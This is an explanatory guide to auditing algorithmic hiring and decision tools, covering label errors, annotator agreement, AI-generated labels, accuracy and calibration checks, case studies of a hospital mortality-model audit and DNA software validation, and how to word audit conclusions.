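In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how label errors affect a model's measured calibration error, which is how far its predicted probabilities differ from actual outcomes. They used five datasets on subjects such as income, employment and credit, and assumed that the existing labels were correct. Without changing the models, they flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random and recalculated the calibration error for each group. On an income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. On every dataset,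 the calibration error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest.

Errors in training labels followed the same pattern, and flipping 5% of the labels could significantly change the results for small groups. Training methods designed to tolerate label errors worked better for the larger group. Adebayo and colleagues caution that real errors may do less damage than random ones. Real errors could also do more damage, because random flips affect every group at the same rate, while the Indian transcribers' corrections mainly affected rural students.

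The retailer's result could depend on a handful of labels. The tool recommended 52 of 80 suitable applicants aged 50 or over, or 65%, and needed to reach 70%. If six of the 28 it passed over had been wrongly labelled suitable, the figure would be 52 out of 74 and the tool would pass. It would also pass if recruiters had wrongly rejected at least 14 older applicants whom it recommended, since 14 such errors would make the figure 66 out of 94.

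In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied this kind of calculation to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Evaluators of COMPAS used rearrest as the label, but the police don't catch everyone who reoffends and may catch some groups more often. The researchers considered what would happen if the true reoffending rate among white defendants were 12 percentage points higher than recorded, enough to match the recorded rate for Black defendants. Under most assumptions about who the uncaught offenders were, the racial disparities in COMPAS's errors would be larger than they appeared. To simplify the calculation, the researchers assumed that nobody was falsely arrested and that the records for Black defendants were complete.

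### Relabelling a sample

To estimate how many labels are wrong, the auditor has people relabel some of the cases. The auditor first reads the annotation guide, which contains the instructions for the recruiters who assign the labels. The auditor checks whether its definition of "suitable" matches the criterion and what instructions it gives for difficult cases, such as a ten-year career gap. Without a guide, the auditor cannot distinguish a label error from a difference of opinion.

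The auditor then draws a random sample within each age group, because a simple random sample might contain too few older applicants. The sample should also include cases with each label, because checking only one label can miss most of the errors. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied 35,618 LinkedIn job postings in which an AI model had marked the remote jobs. Nearly all the jobs it marked were remote, so an auditor who checked only those would have found few errors. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar ones it found, so a researcher relying on the labels would have underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

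The retailer's test file has about 200 applicants aged 50 or over, few enough for the auditor to relabel them all. For the 800 younger applicants, the auditor could draw 100 of the 320 labelled suitable and 100 of the 480 labelled unsuitable. The auditor then has to weight each application in the first sample by 3.2 and each in the second by 4.8, because that is how many applications each one represents.

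The more labels an auditor checks, the more precise the estimated error rate. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%. If 50 of 500 are wrong, it runs from about 7% to 13%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) found that the samples researchers inspect tend to be too small for sound conclusions.

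At least two people should relabel each application without knowing the original label, the tool's recommendation, each other's answers or, if possible, the applicant's age. In Farahat's study, a person's judgments of which jobs were remote followed salary about three times as closely when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although Farahat calls this suggestive rather than conclusive. Hiding information can also remove evidence that labelers need. When Farahat removed whole sentences that mentioned pay, he also removed the evidence of remote work in 6% to 12% of postings. Similarly, an auditor who deletes every date from a CV hides the applicant's age but also the length of their experience. It would be better to replace the dates with durations, such as "four years as a cashier", and drop the oldest jobs if the guide gives them no weight.

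If the two readers disagree, a third can decide. The auditor then counts how many original labels differ from the settled ones, separately for each age group and each label. An overall error rate can be misleading. In the example of groups A and B, only 8% of all group B's labels were wrong, but 29% of its "suitable" labels were. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends the same breakdown for labels produced by AI. The auditor should then recalculate sensitivity with the settled labels to show whether the errors change the finding.

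Error rates of this size are not unusual. Klie and colleagues cite estimates of about 6% for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, and up to 30% for a dataset of text labelled by emotion.

Software can suggest which labels to reread. Adebayo and colleagues rank training labels by their estimated influence on a group's result. When they deliberately flipped some labels as a test, this ranking found more of them than other methods did. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an audit that looks for patterns in the disagreements between labels and a model's predictions, so it doesn't need a set of labels known to be correct. The audit works less well if the model has learned the annotators' systematic errors, and the paper presents the results as indicators of bias rather than error rates. An auditor can use these tools to find more mistakes,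 but should estimate the error rate from the random sample alone.

### How well do annotators agree?

Relabelling also shows how often two annotators reach the same answer. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but annotators can agree often just by chance, particularly if one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of cases on which the annotators agree. *C* is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each used each label just as often but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

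Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 cases positive and agree on 86 cases:

1. They both mark three cases positive and 83 negative. Each also marks seven cases positive that the other marks negative. *A* is 0.86.
2. By chance, both would mark a case positive with probability 0.1 × 0.1 and negative with probability 0.9 × 0.9. *C* is 0.01 + 0.81, or 0.82.
3. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

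If they had each marked 50 cases positive and still agreed on 86, *C* would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.72.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a strength or a flaw. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases but kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. They prefer the B-statistic, which is less sensitive to rare labels. It would be 0.84 for the two annotators above. But those annotators marked 17 cases positive between them and agreed on only three, so the low kappa is the more useful warning if the positive cases matter most.

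An auditor can avoid the dispute by reporting agreement on each label separately. Shankar and Bangdiwala trace this solution to work by Cicchetti and Feinstein. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases both annotators marked positive, divided by the total number of positive marks. Here it is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Negative agreement, calculated the same way, is 166 ÷ 180, or 92%.

This shows a weakness in the retailer's criterion, which requires two recruiters to give the same label to at least 85% of applications. The two annotators in the example would meet that criterion if recruiters marked only 10% of applicants as suitable, so the auditor should add a minimum for positive agreement in each age group. If more than two recruiters label the applications, or some labels are missing, Klie and colleagues recommend Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure.

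Even high agreement does not prove that labels are right. Recruiters who share a prejudice will agree with each other. Two accountants would easily have agreed on what each patient in the Obermeyer study cost, but cost was a poor measure of how much care patients needed.

### Labels produced by AI

AI models can now label data far more cheaply than people can. The auditor should ask whether a person or a model produced each label, because the answer can change the result of an audit.

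In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) tested software that outlines the bones and discs of the neck on medical scans. They scored the same outputs for 76 scans twice, once against outlines that radiologists had reviewed and once against outlines from another AI model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score was 0.897 against the expert outlines and 0.973 against the AI outlines. Both models had learned partly from the same expert outlines, so they made similar mistakes.

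The choice of labels also affected the fairness results. Of 63 tests for differences by sex, race or age, none was statistically significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the AI labels, all for age. The difference between age groups was smaller with the AI labels, falling from 2.7 points to 0.6 on a 100-point scale, but scores within each group varied so little that it was statistically significant. Juni and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of a difference as well as its significance. Their evidence comes from a single hospital system and a type of scan on which the software already performed well.

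The retailer could have the same problem. If a language model labels its applications and the tool relies on a similar model, high measured sensitivity may only show that the two models give the same answers about applicants.

Choosing the most accurate AI labeller doesn't solve this, because two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of a drug's side effects in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeller with 85% accuracy and random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two other labellers were each about 94% accurate. The one that mostly missed side effects among treated patients produced an estimate of 0.37, and the one that mostly missed them among untreated patients produced 1.43.

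Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a reading programme in which trained people had graded the children's essays. The original estimate of the programme's effect was 0.44. With eight AI models as graders, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model whose grades correlated best with the human ones did not give the estimate closest to the original. In a second study, on Russian television news, using labels from some models reversed the original finding. The two models at the extremes of the essay test were much weaker than today's best, and newer ones may differ less. But Yang and Wang argue more generally that auditors need to know which cases a labeller gets wrong.

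A company can compare an AI labeller with human annotators before relying on it. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a test in which at least three people label 50 to 100 cases, and the model has to match their consensus at least as well as an individual person does. The retailer would need that many cases in each age group. A model that shares the annotators' bias could pass, so the test can't replace a check of validity.

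Having a person approve the AI's labels is a limited safeguard. The same paper cites evidence that suggested labels can make people less accurate when the model is wrong, because they accept the suggestions uncritically. The auditor's readers should therefore record their own labels before seeing the AI's.

### Records to ask for

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the annotation guide, with dates | Separate label errors from faults in the rules, and find labels made under older rules |
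| Each annotator's label, before anyone settled disagreements | Calculate agreement and find cases that divided the annotators |
| A code for the annotator and the date of each label | Find a recruiter who is unusually strict with one group, or standards that drift over time |
| The rule for settling disagreements | Check whether a majority or a manager decided |
| The source of each label (a person, a model, or both) and the model's version | Check that the labels are independent of the tool |
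| The application as the annotator saw it | Label it again |
| A separate measure of suitability | Check validity |

When three people label the same item, a majority vote reduces their labels to one. A developer needs only that label to train a tool, so the individual labels are easily lost. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

Published datasets give some idea of which other records may be missing. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, and about half of the papers used human annotators. Of those, 60% described the annotation scheme, showed the annotators' screen or published the guidelines. Agreement between annotators was reported in 52%, but an error rate in only 18%. Among papers that had to combine several labels into one, 46% did not clearly explain how they did it. The researchers consider these figures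 optimistic because the papers came from leading conferences. However, a team may keep records that it doesn't publish.

Privacy rules can lead employers to delete the applications themselves. The retailer promised to delete unsuccessful applications within six months, and after that nobody can check whether its recruiters rejected suitable people. It could have a sample relabelled before the deadline and then keep only the labels, the age groups and the readers' reasons, without names or CVs.

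### When there is no correct answer

These checks assume that a label can be right or wrong. Critics may object that "suitable" is a matter of judgement, since two experienced recruiters can read the same application carefully and disagree, and a third opinion doesn't make either of them wrong. Klie and colleagues accept that some tasks are subjective and that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean poor labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a new way to test whether AI can replace human annotators, and allows a wider margin on tasks where people disagree more.

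The objection is a good reason not to force every disagreement into a single answer, but auditors can still check labels. Klie and colleagues point out that it is often much easier to recognise a wrong label than to agree on the right one. For example, a recruiter who rejects a cashier for lacking a driving licence has made a mistake if the job involves no driving. The auditor can also ask recruiters to reassess some of the same applications a month later. If they contradict their earlier decisions on 15% of them, that part of the disagreement isn't a difference in values.

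Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health has no single correct measure either, so they used several, from blood pressure to the number of chronic conditions, and found that Black patients were sicker on all of them. The retailer's auditor can also calculate sensitivity under each reader's labels. If the tool recommends 58% of suitable older applicants by one reader's labels and 66% by the other's, it fails the 70% threshold whichever reader is right. If the figures are 64% and 72%, the auditor should report both and say that the result depends on whose judgement the retailer accepts. In that case, selection rates may be a better main measure.

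## Checking claims about accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's answer matches the label. In the 1,000 test cases, the retailer's tool made 300 correct recommendations and 510 correct rejections, so its accuracy is 81%, just above the retailer's 80% minimum. An auditor with the test file can confirm this in a few minutes. Accuracy is often the easiest figure in an audit to recompute, because it doesn't require applicants' ages, a reference population or a choice between competing definitions.

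Accuracy is easy to misread because it depends on how common suitable applicants are. Suppose 1,000 people apply to be a regional manager and 50 of them (5%) are suitable. A tool that recommends nobody is right about the other 950, so it is 95% accurate but useless. Another tool recommends 40 of the 50 suitable applicants and 80 unsuitable ones. It is right about 910 people (91%), so it looks worse than the first tool.

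The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a similar example in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of the emails in an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine message. The ICO suggests looking at sensitivity and at precision, the share of positive answers that are correct. The second tool's precision is 40 out of 120, or 33%, so recruiters would interview two unsuitable people for every suitable one. For the retailer's shop jobs, precision is 300 out of 390, or 77%.

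A simple safeguard is to compare a system's accuracy with the accuracy of giving everyone the same answer. Rejecting all 1,000 test applicants would be 60% accurate, so the retailer's 81% is a real improvement. For *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the ICO audited providers of hiring tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Most had measured accuracy before launch, but one had done no formal test and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". That tool gave managers only indicative grades, and the ICO said this standard would usually be too low for a tool that makes decisions without human intervention.

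### What the company tested

An accuracy figure applies only to one version of a system, one set of cases and one cut-off. When the retailer lowered the cut-off score for applicants, the tool made 60 more correct recommendations and 150 more wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 72%. The auditor therefore needs all three details and should also ask who labelled the cases. The ICO warns in *Statistical accuracy* that a figure based on wrong labels is unreliable.

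An advertised accuracy figure may hold only for the kind of data used in the test. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) that the company had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate without testing it. Workado sold the detector mainly to marketers and other writers. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On other kinds of text, their best result was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

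The 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, but the FTC's press release called it an "accuracy rate". Workado settled, and the FTC's final order requires the company to have and keep reliable evidence for any accuracy claim it makes.

### Test cases that the system has already seen

Training cases that end up in the test file can inflate the accuracy figure. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 1,000 test applications were also in the training file. The tool gets 194 of those right (97%), but only 616 of the other 800 (77%). Its overall accuracy of 81% meets the 80% criterion, but its accuracy on new applications does not.

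To check whether the training and test files overlap, the auditor compares their application numbers, then searches for near-duplicates, such as two applications from the same person a month apart. The auditor should also ask how often the developers used the test file. If they tried 30 versions of the tool and kept the one with the best test score, they fitted the tool to the test file even if they never trained on it.

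Most of the providers the ICO audited kept training and test data apart, for example in separate databases. One, which had collected candidates' profiles from job networking sites and data vendors, had tried to divide its database into training, testing and validation sets, but the ICO couldn't see how it kept them separate in practice. If the retailer can't show how its training and test data were kept separate either, the auditor should discard the old test and draw new cases from applications received after training ended.

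### Running the system again

The auditor should next run the test cases through the version now in use and compare the results one applicant at a time, because changes can cancel out in the total. If an update corrected 40 old errors and introduced 40 new ones, accuracy would still be 81%, although the tool would have changed its recommendation for 80 people.

The auditor then breaks the results down by group, and here too accuracy can hide a problem. This is how the retailer's results could divide by age:

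| | Under 50 | 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants recommended | 248 of 320 (78%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Unsuitable applicants turned down | 400 of 480 (83%) | 110 of 120 (92%) |
| Correct answers | 648 of 800 (81%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

The tool has lower sensitivity among older applicants, but it also rejects a larger share of the unsuitable ones, so its accuracy is the same for both groups.

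### Has the test refuted the claim?

Suppose a supplier claims that its screening tool is 92% accurate. The auditor runs 400 new cases through it and the tool gets 356 right, or 89%. The usual 95% confidence interval takes two steps:

1. The standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 400), or 0.0156.
2. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 85.9% to 92.1%.

The interval includes 92%, so the test does not refute the supplier's claim, but it comes close. A tool that was really 92% accurate would get 356 or fewer of 400 cases right only about 2% of the time. Wilson's method, which is more dependable for percentages near 0 or 100, gives an interval from 85.6% to 91.7%, which just excludes 92%. When the verdict depends on the formula, the auditor should call the result inconclusive and test more cases. If the tool got 3,560 of 4,000 right, both methods would give an interval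 from about 88% to 90%, which excludes the claimed 92%.

The auditor hasn't confirmed the claim either, since the interval also includes 87%. If the contract requires 92%, the supplier should have to run a test large enough to show it.

### Calibration

Many tools give each applicant a probability of being suitable as well as a yes or no. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 applicants given a 70% probability are in fact suitable.

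An auditor can check this by dividing the number of positive labels by the sum of the system's probabilities, which is the number of positives it predicted. If the retailer's tool gives its 1,000 test applicants probabilities that add up to 320, and 400 of them are suitable, the ratio is 1.25, so the tool underestimates how many applicants are suitable. A ratio of 1 is ideal, but it can also result from errors that cancel out, such as probabilities that are too high for cashiers and too low for supervisors. The auditor should therefore also sort the cases by probability, divide them into perhaps five equal groups and compare the average probability in each group with the actual share of positive labels.

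Calibration and accuracy are different properties. A tool that gave every applicant a 40% chance would have a perfect ratio in the retailer's test, but nobody could use it to choose between applicants. A tool can also rank applicants correctly but give them all probabilities that are too low. This does little harm if recruiters work down the list from the top, but it matters more if they interview everyone above 50%.

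### Change over time

A system can become less accurate after it is tested, as the people it assesses change. The ICO calls this "concept / model drift" and points out that people may also adapt to a system, as applicants do when they copy phrases from a job advertisement. It advises companies to decide in advance how much change should lead them to retrain the system. If the skills needed for a job are likely to change every two years, the company should reconsider its CV-scoring model at least that often.

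Accuracy alone can fail to reveal a change in the applicant pool. Suppose a new advertising campaign attracts many more applicants and the suitable share falls from 40% to 20%, while the tool's sensitivity stays at 75% and its specificity at 85%. Accuracy rises from 81% to 83% because the tool is better at recognising unsuitable applicants, who now make up more of the pool. But precision falls from 77% to 56%, so 44% of the people it recommends are unsuitable.

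To compare the test with current use, the auditor can draw a sample from the last few months, have recruiters label it without seeing the tool's recommendations, and recalculate all four figures. The auditor should also check that recruiters still use the cut-off from the test.

### Outcomes known only for the people hired

The retailer might prefer to judge the tool by how well new hires do the job. Suppose the retailer hires 150 of the 390 applicants the tool recommended, and after six months managers rate 126 of the 150 as good workers. The retailer announces that the tool is "84% accurate".

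The 84% figure is the precision among people the retailer hired. It leaves out the 240 recommended applicants who were not hired, and recruiters may have picked the best 150 themselves. It also leaves out the 610 applicants the tool turned down, so it would be the same whether the tool had rejected ten good workers or 300.

To check the tool's accuracy, the retailer has to learn about the applicants it rejected, which more records of the people it hired won't show. It could invite a random 60 of the 610 rejected applicants to a short practical test, without telling the assessors which applicants the tool had rejected. If ten pass, the tool probably turned down about 100 people who would have passed, with a 95% interval (by Wilson's method) of roughly 57 to 171. The people recruiters sometimes hire against the tool's advice are not a good substitute for a random sample, because the recruiters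 chose them for their promise.

Random checks are harder to justify when a wrong decision is dangerous. A shop can interview 60 extra people at little risk, but a parole board can't release prisoners at random to see who reoffends. The auditor then has to use a substitute for the outcome and report how closely the two are related.

### An audit of models that predict death

Doctors at Stanford's hospital needed such a substitute when they audited two models that predict whether a patient will die within about a year. The hospital wanted to use the predictions to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care they want near the end of life. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes the audit in unusual detail. One model came from the health records software company Epic and used 46 pieces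 of information about each patient. Stanford built the other, which used 13,189.

The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year, or within two years for patients in primary care, because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. An answer of "no" counted as a positive label. In primary care, the team asked 79 clinicians about 386 patients, and 70 replied, providing 338 usable labels. In general hospital medicine, 18 of 22 clinicians provided 409 labels, and two cancer doctors provided another 202. The team then matched the labels to the models' predictions and to patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity.

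The last two columns of this table follow from the counts that Lu and colleagues published:

| Patients and model | Cases | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of one answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 37% | 83% | 86% | 80% |
| Cancer inpatients, Epic | 150 | 27% | 88% | 46% | 70% |
| Cancer inpatients, Stanford | 114 | 89% | 82% | 79% | 69% |
| General inpatients, Epic | 305 | 20% | 76% | 62% | 56% |
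| General inpatients, Stanford | 225 | 69% | 80% | 79% | 56% |

In primary care, the Epic model was 86% accurate but missed 43 of the 68 patients whose deaths would not have surprised their clinicians. Several clinicians cared most about precision, which was at least 76% everywhere. A hospital with time for only a few conversations could reasonably choose a model that flags few patients and is usually right about them, but a hospital that wants to reach most patients who need a conversation could not rely on the Epic model at these cut-offs.

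The breakdown by group showed a larger failure. Among cancer inpatients recorded as Hispanic or Latino with race "Other", the Epic model flagged two of the 22 with positive labels, and none of the 13 men among them. Many other groups had fewer than ten relevant patients. For some of these, the team's method produced intervals of zero width, as if a result from one patient were certain. Lu and colleagues recommend using exact intervals for small samples and publishing the counts behind every percentage.

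The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting (145, 88 and 111 in the three settings), spread over eight to ten months. Analysis took the most time, averaging 48 hours. Where the team used chocolates, arranging them took about 24 hours, while the clinicians took about seven hours to answer the questions. Lu and colleagues estimate that repeating the audit would take about 75 hours per setting. By comparison, AstraZeneca's company-wide audit of procedures took about 2,000 hours.

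The labels are the main weakness. In earlier studies, the surprise question's sensitivity in predicting deaths ranged from 12% to 93%. The calibration results are especially hard to interpret. In primary care, there were 4.1 positive labels for every death the Epic model predicted, but the model predicted deaths within one year and the question used there covered two years. A doctor may also be unsurprised by the death of a patient who will probably live, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a model underestimates risk.

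The comparison probably favours Stanford's model. Clinicians could see the Stanford model's flag in patients' records while they answered, and one of the cancer doctors sometimes consulted it. Stanford's scores were also up to date, whereas the team could extract Epic's only once per setting. For cancer patients, Epic's scores dated from June 2021, while the labels ran from August 2021 to March 2022. The team also had to drop between a quarter and nearly half of the hospital labels because it couldn't match them to a prediction and a patient's details.

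### DNA software that meets the standard

An organisation can test a system, satisfy the relevant standard and still not establish when the system is accurate enough to use. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, April 2026) found this problem in software that US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. The software compares a suspect's DNA with a sample that may contain DNA from several people. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they did not.

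Each laboratory has to validate the software before using it in cases. The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, sets out what the validation must include. Judges may rely on the standard, and in one federal case the court treated compliance with it as a reason to admit the evidence.

Jin and colleagues collected five validation reports on a program called STRmix from a public repository. Four laboratories had written the reports between 2016 and 2024, and together they run to more than 280 pages. The researchers listed every action that the standard requires of laboratories with the word "shall", read each requirement as permissively as possible, and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy it. On this reading, all five reports could pass. They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and factsheet and compared those aims with what the laboratories had done.

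The reports fell short of those aims in several ways:

- **People left out of the test.** An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. Two laboratories gave the software the true number instead. In a New York report that used analysts' estimates, they had guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples.
- **Easy or few cases.** All five reports measured accuracy only on DNA from one person, although the standard also allows simple two-person mixtures. To check whether repeated runs gave similar results on mixtures, Maryland used a single four-person sample.
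- **No threshold.** Laboratories described results as "high" or "expected" without having defined either. Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software performed as expected.
- **No limits on use.** None of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out particular types of sample. New York's reports explained that a trained analyst would notice some errors, but nobody had tested whether analysts did.

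The validation records also left out information that outsiders needed to check the conclusions. They described test samples as "varying" in the amount and proportions of DNA, often without giving the full ranges. According to one New York report, people who had not contributed to a sample received very low ratios or zero, but its charts showed several false positives without listing the exact values. A defence expert could not tell from such a report whether the laboratory had tested anything like the sample in the case.

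Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors. Laboratories can do both with very little testing. The standard also requires samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework but doesn't require the laboratory to write down what that casework is.

The study provides better evidence of what the standard permits than of how laboratories respond to it. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance. A stricter assessor might have failed some of them. The five reports are also a small share of the validations that must exist, since 91 US laboratories use STRmix. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them experience and a possible stake in the debate. Even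 so, older reports could pass, which supports the argument that laboratories didn't have to improve their practices to comply.

The retailer's accuracy criterion has some of the same gaps. It sets a threshold of 80% but doesn't specify which jobs the test must cover, whether recruiters take part, or what happens if the tool fails. The retailer could add that recruiters will read all applications for supervisor jobs without the tool if it misses the threshold for those jobs.

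### Systems that write free text

Suppose the retailer adds a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant for the recruiter. Two good paragraphs about the same person may share almost no sentences, so the auditor can't measure accuracy by counting matches with a label. Someone has to define what makes a paragraph correct before the auditor can measure accuracy.

An auditor can split each paragraph into separate statements, such as "She worked as a cashier for four years", and check each against the application. The measured accuracy depends on whether the auditor counts statements or whole paragraphs. If each paragraph contains eight statements and 95% of all statements are correct, about a third of the paragraphs contain at least one error, assuming errors occur independently. The auditor should report accuracy for both statements and paragraphs, because a single false statement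 may lead a recruiter to reject the applicant.

A paragraph can also be true but leave out the applicant's best qualification. To measure omissions, two readers can list the important facts in each application before seeing the paragraph, then count how many appear in it. The auditor should also generate several paragraphs from the same application, since many language models give different answers on different runs.

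Checking thousands of paragraphs by hand is expensive, so auditors often use a program to score the text, but the program can also make mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit* (July 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang documented such mistakes while auditing five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They tested two small open models on 200 questions from each benchmark, changing the questions slightly to see whether the scores changed only when they should.

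For one model on one benchmark, the scoring program could extract an answer from only 44% of responses. It marked the rest as wrong, so the model would have scored 44% even if all its answers had been correct. Changing a question's format also affected how the model phrased its answer, and therefore whether the program could read it, so the score could change even if the model's knowledge didn't.

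Li and colleagues found four other types of failure:

- Some changes to the questions never reached the model, so its answers seemed perfectly stable.
- Scoring rules were wrong. One model scored 99% on a test of stereotypes, apparently for fairness, because the program counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
- A faulty calculation treated the original and changed versions of a question as unrelated, which distorted the confidence intervals.
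- The same number could have opposite meanings. One model's answers didn't change when the researchers changed the demographic group in a question. This could mean that it was fair, but it was also answering barely better than chance.

The researchers introduced one of the scoring errors while fixing something else, and noticed it only when they inspected the raw outputs. None of the ten combinations could have passed all six checks, because the researchers had not yet implemented two of the checks.

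This is a single case study of the researchers' own software, and they don't claim that other audits fail in the same ways or as often. They solved the 44% problem by comparing the probabilities the model gave to fixed answer options. That works for multiple-choice questions, but the retailer's auditor has to score paragraphs because that is what its recruiters read. The auditor should report unreadable answers separately instead of counting them as wrong, and have people score a random sample without seeing the program's marks.

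## Writing the audit report, and what published reports contain

Few people who rely on an audit see the test files. Applicants, regulators and the retailer's board read the report, or only its summary, so badly worded conclusions can mislead them even if the tests were careful.

### What the report should contain

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts financial auditing methods to AI. Under the proposal, the auditor publishes the criteria, states whether the system meets each one, and gives an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditee can point out factual errors and important omissions in a draft. The researchers all work for a company that has used the framework to audit hiring tools since 2022, so they have experience with such audits but also an interest in selling them.

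*Frontier AI Auditing* asks auditors to list anything they left out and why, such as because they ran out of time or were refused access. It also asks them to explain their reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. The company's board would receive the full report, while the public might get only a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

For the retailer, the main parts of a report could look like this:

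| Part | What the auditor could write |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3.2 of the tool for shop jobs. We did not examine the software that ranks office applicants. |
| Period | Applications received from January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
| Criteria | See the attached list. The head of recruitment approved the thresholds on January 12, 2026, before anyone ran the tests. |
| Records seen | The test file, the training file, the annotation guide, and complete records for 170 of 200 applications that we drew at random |
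| Records refused or missing | The supplier of the CV-conversion software declined to share its test results. The retailer could not find complete records for the other 30 applications. |
| Tests | We ran the 1,000 test applications through the tool again and recalculated its accuracy and its sensitivity for each age group. |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval for each rate. We did not check the recruiters' labels. |
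| Assurance | Reasonable for the test results. Limited for the deletion of old applications, because we searched only one of four backups. |
| Independence | The retailer paid our fee. We have sold it no other services. |

Readers need the date in the criteria row to see that the retailer set its thresholds before the tests.

The report should define its scope carefully because readers tend to apply a finding to things the auditor never examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an "abstraction error". A company's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal system is not. If the retailer advertises that its "hiring software" passed an audit, office applicants will assume that the audit covered them. A change of settings can also make a finding out of date even if the underlying model stays the same, so the report should name the changes that would end its validity, such as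 a new version of the tool or a different cut-off.

Readers also need to know who ran each test. Lam and colleagues prefer to let the auditee test its own system while the auditor checks the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. They argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge them impartially. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives auditors a larger role, in which they define their own metrics instead of checking the company's. Lam's approach saves time at a company with hundreds of algorithms and a competent internal audit team. For a single tool and 1,000 applications, the auditor should run the test, because a retailer that runs it could more easily choose favourable cases.

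### Rewriting a conclusion

Suppose the auditor drafts this sentence: "The audit confirmed that the tool is accurate and fair to applicants of all ages." The evidence is that the tool agreed with the recruiters' labels in 810 of 1,000 test cases and recommended 300 of the 400 applicants labelled suitable.

Almost every word overstates what the auditor found. "Accurate" leaves out the figure of 81% and implies that the recruiters were right, which nobody checked. "Fair" could mean many things, but the auditor compared only sensitivity. "All ages" omits the result for the oldest group. "The tool" includes future versions, which may behave differently.

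The evidence supports this version:

> We tested version 3.2 of the tool on 1,000 randomly selected applications for shop jobs from 2025. Its recommendations matched the recruiters' labels in 81% of cases. Of the applicants whom recruiters had labelled suitable, it recommended 80% of those under 30, 75% of those aged 30 to 49 and 65% of those aged 50 or over. The retailer had set a minimum of 70% for every group. We did not assess whether the recruiters' labels were right.

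The auditor should add that the figure for the oldest group comes from only 80 people and has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 75%, so the finding of failure covers only the test applications.

This version is much longer than the original, and the retailer may want one short enough for its website. A short sentence can also be accurate: "In our test, the tool recommended 65% of the applicants aged 50 or over whom recruiters considered suitable, below the retailer's minimum of 70%."

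An auditor can also overclaim unfairness. The statement "The tool discriminates against older applicants" goes beyond the evidence, because a few wrong labels could explain the shortfall.

### Degrees of assurance

Financial auditors word their conclusions differently for reasonable and limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states the conclusion directly and writes, "In our opinion, the retailer answered every request for an explanation within 30 days." With limited assurance, the auditor writes that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. To justify the direct statement, the auditor might trace every request from the inbox to a reply. Reading the policy and checking ten replies would support only the limited-assurance wording.

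A report that says the auditor found no evidence of a problem has to give the number of cases checked, because readers can easily take the statement to mean that there is no problem. Suppose the CV-conversion software drops a page from 5% of applications. An auditor who checks 20 random applications has a 36% chance of seeing no missing pages and truthfully reporting no evidence of a fault. For an auditor who checks 100, the chance is less than 1%.

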